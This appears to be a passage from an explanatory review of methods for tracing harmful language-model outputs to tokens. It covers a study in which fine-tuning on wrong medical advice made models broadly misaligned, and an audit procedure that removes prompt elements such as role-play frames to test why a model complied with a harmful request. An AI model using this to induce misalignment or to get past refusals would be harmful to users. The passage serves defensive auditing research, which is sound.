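The cause of a harmful output may lie in the training data. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, looked for it at the level of single tokens in 6,849 pieces of fluent but wrong medical advice. They started from a published version of Llama 3.1 8B that this kind of advice had made broadly misaligned. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\Delta\theta$ the change from fine-tuning. The score of a training token $y_i$ is the increase in its log-probability:

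$$s_i=\log p_{\theta_0+\Delta\theta}(y_i)-\log p_{\theta_0}(y_i),$$

given the question and the preceding words of the response. For a small fraction of the change, this becomes the gradient with respect to the weights times $\Delta\theta$, a signed product in weight space. The full score is related to that product much as erasure is related to gradient times input. The researchers also computed an approximation to the product, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the full score's.

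The top 5% of tokens held 32% of the total positive score. In Llama, words that express unjustified certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", were 2.4 times as common as normal among the top 1% of tokens, while medical terms were less than a sixth as common as normal. Masud and Parvez then trained new, smaller models on the same texts but ignored the loss on the top 40% of tokens. The models still read those tokens but didn't learn to produce them. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions, with 100 samples per question.

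| Tokens left out of the loss | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top 40% by score | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The reductions are 23-fold and 36-fold. The causal evidence is stronger than in most attribution studies because the researchers retrained the models and included a random control. The exact factors are uncertain, since the Qwen figure is based on a single misaligned answer in 800 and each condition had only one training run.

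The experiment shows that the top tokens matter, but it doesn't show that this score is needed to find them. The scores correlated at 0.68 with how surprising each token was to the original model. Surprising tokens have the largest losses, so leaving them out removes far more of the training signal than leaving out random ones. The gradient norm would also favour them, because the gradient of $\log p$ tends to grow as $p$ shrinks. Leaving out the top tokens by surprise or by gradient norm might have prevented the misalignment equally well, and surprise is easier to compute because it doesn't require a fine-tuned model. Masud and Parvez list a random mask matched for surprise as future work.

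They do offer evidence against the simplest objection, that the new models just learned less. Compared with random masking, the top mask raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of 3.7 on words of certainty but only 1.3 on medical terms. Part of that difference is expected, because the mask mostly spared medical terms. The interpretation in terms of certainty is also less well supported than the masking result, because in Qwen the link to certainty largely disappeared after the researchers controlled for how surprising the words were.

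This method explains a tendency rather than a single output. An auditor examining one harmful answer would need a score that links training tokens to that answer, and would then face the disagreement Schoenegger and Roth found among training-data methods.

### A procedure for the audit

None of these studies tested whether another reduction of the same map would have changed its finding. *First Token Matters* reports one set of scores, *TAME* masks by one ranking, GrAInS changes the map and the rule together, and OpenAI's comparison omits the gradient by itself. In the gradient studies, the missing comparison would have taken very little extra computation, since a norm and a signed product can be computed from the same stored vectors. The procedure below includes this comparison.

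1. **Write down the question and the reduction before computing anything.** The record should name the output score, the alternative response, what stays fixed, the tokens eligible for credit, the rule for each token's vector, and how many tokens to remove later. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* explains why this matters when the analyst has an interest in the answer, but an honest analyst can also drift toward the map that looks most sensible.

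2. **Check that the output score tracks the behaviour.** The auditor samples perhaps fifty responses to similar prompts, labels them as compliant or refusing, and sees whether the score separates the two groups. If "Okay" opens both kinds, the score needs a later part of the response.

3. **Compute the map once and report two reductions.** The second should differ from the first in the property most likely to matter. For the question of compliance, that means a gradient norm beside the signed score. For an internal latent, it means the gradient alone beside the product. If the two lists share their top tokens, the finding doesn't depend on this choice. If they don't, both sets go forward to the next step.

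4. **Remove the top tokens and score the original output again.** Nguyen points out that a test should change only the eligible tokens and measure the same score that the attribution explained. The auditor should repeat the removal with several random sets of the same size, and preferably with words of similar rarity. It also helps to try a neutral replacement as well as deletion, because the way of removing a token can decide which method looks best.

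5. **Remove the same tokens and let the model answer afresh.** Scoring the old answer shows whether the attribution was faithful to the score. Only a new answer shows whether the model still misbehaves, and Nguyen treats the two as different questions. One new response isn't enough when the model samples its words. If it complied in 30 of 50 attempts before the removal and 10 of 50 after, the difference is 40 percentage points with a standard error of about 9. With ten attempts each, the same rates would have a standard error of 20.

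6. **Confirm that the shortened prompt still asks for something harmful.** Yang and colleagues made harmless versions of harmful requests by changing very few words, for example by turning a request for a tutorial on making a bomb into one on building a model. Deleting "bomb" would stop the harmful answer too, but it would only show that the model answers the question it gets. The informative removals are those that leave the request intact, such as a role-play frame, a retrieved document or a line in the system prompt.

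If removing the top tokens lowers the rate of harmful answers no more than removing random ones does, the auditor should report that the attribution failed for this output and include both rankings.
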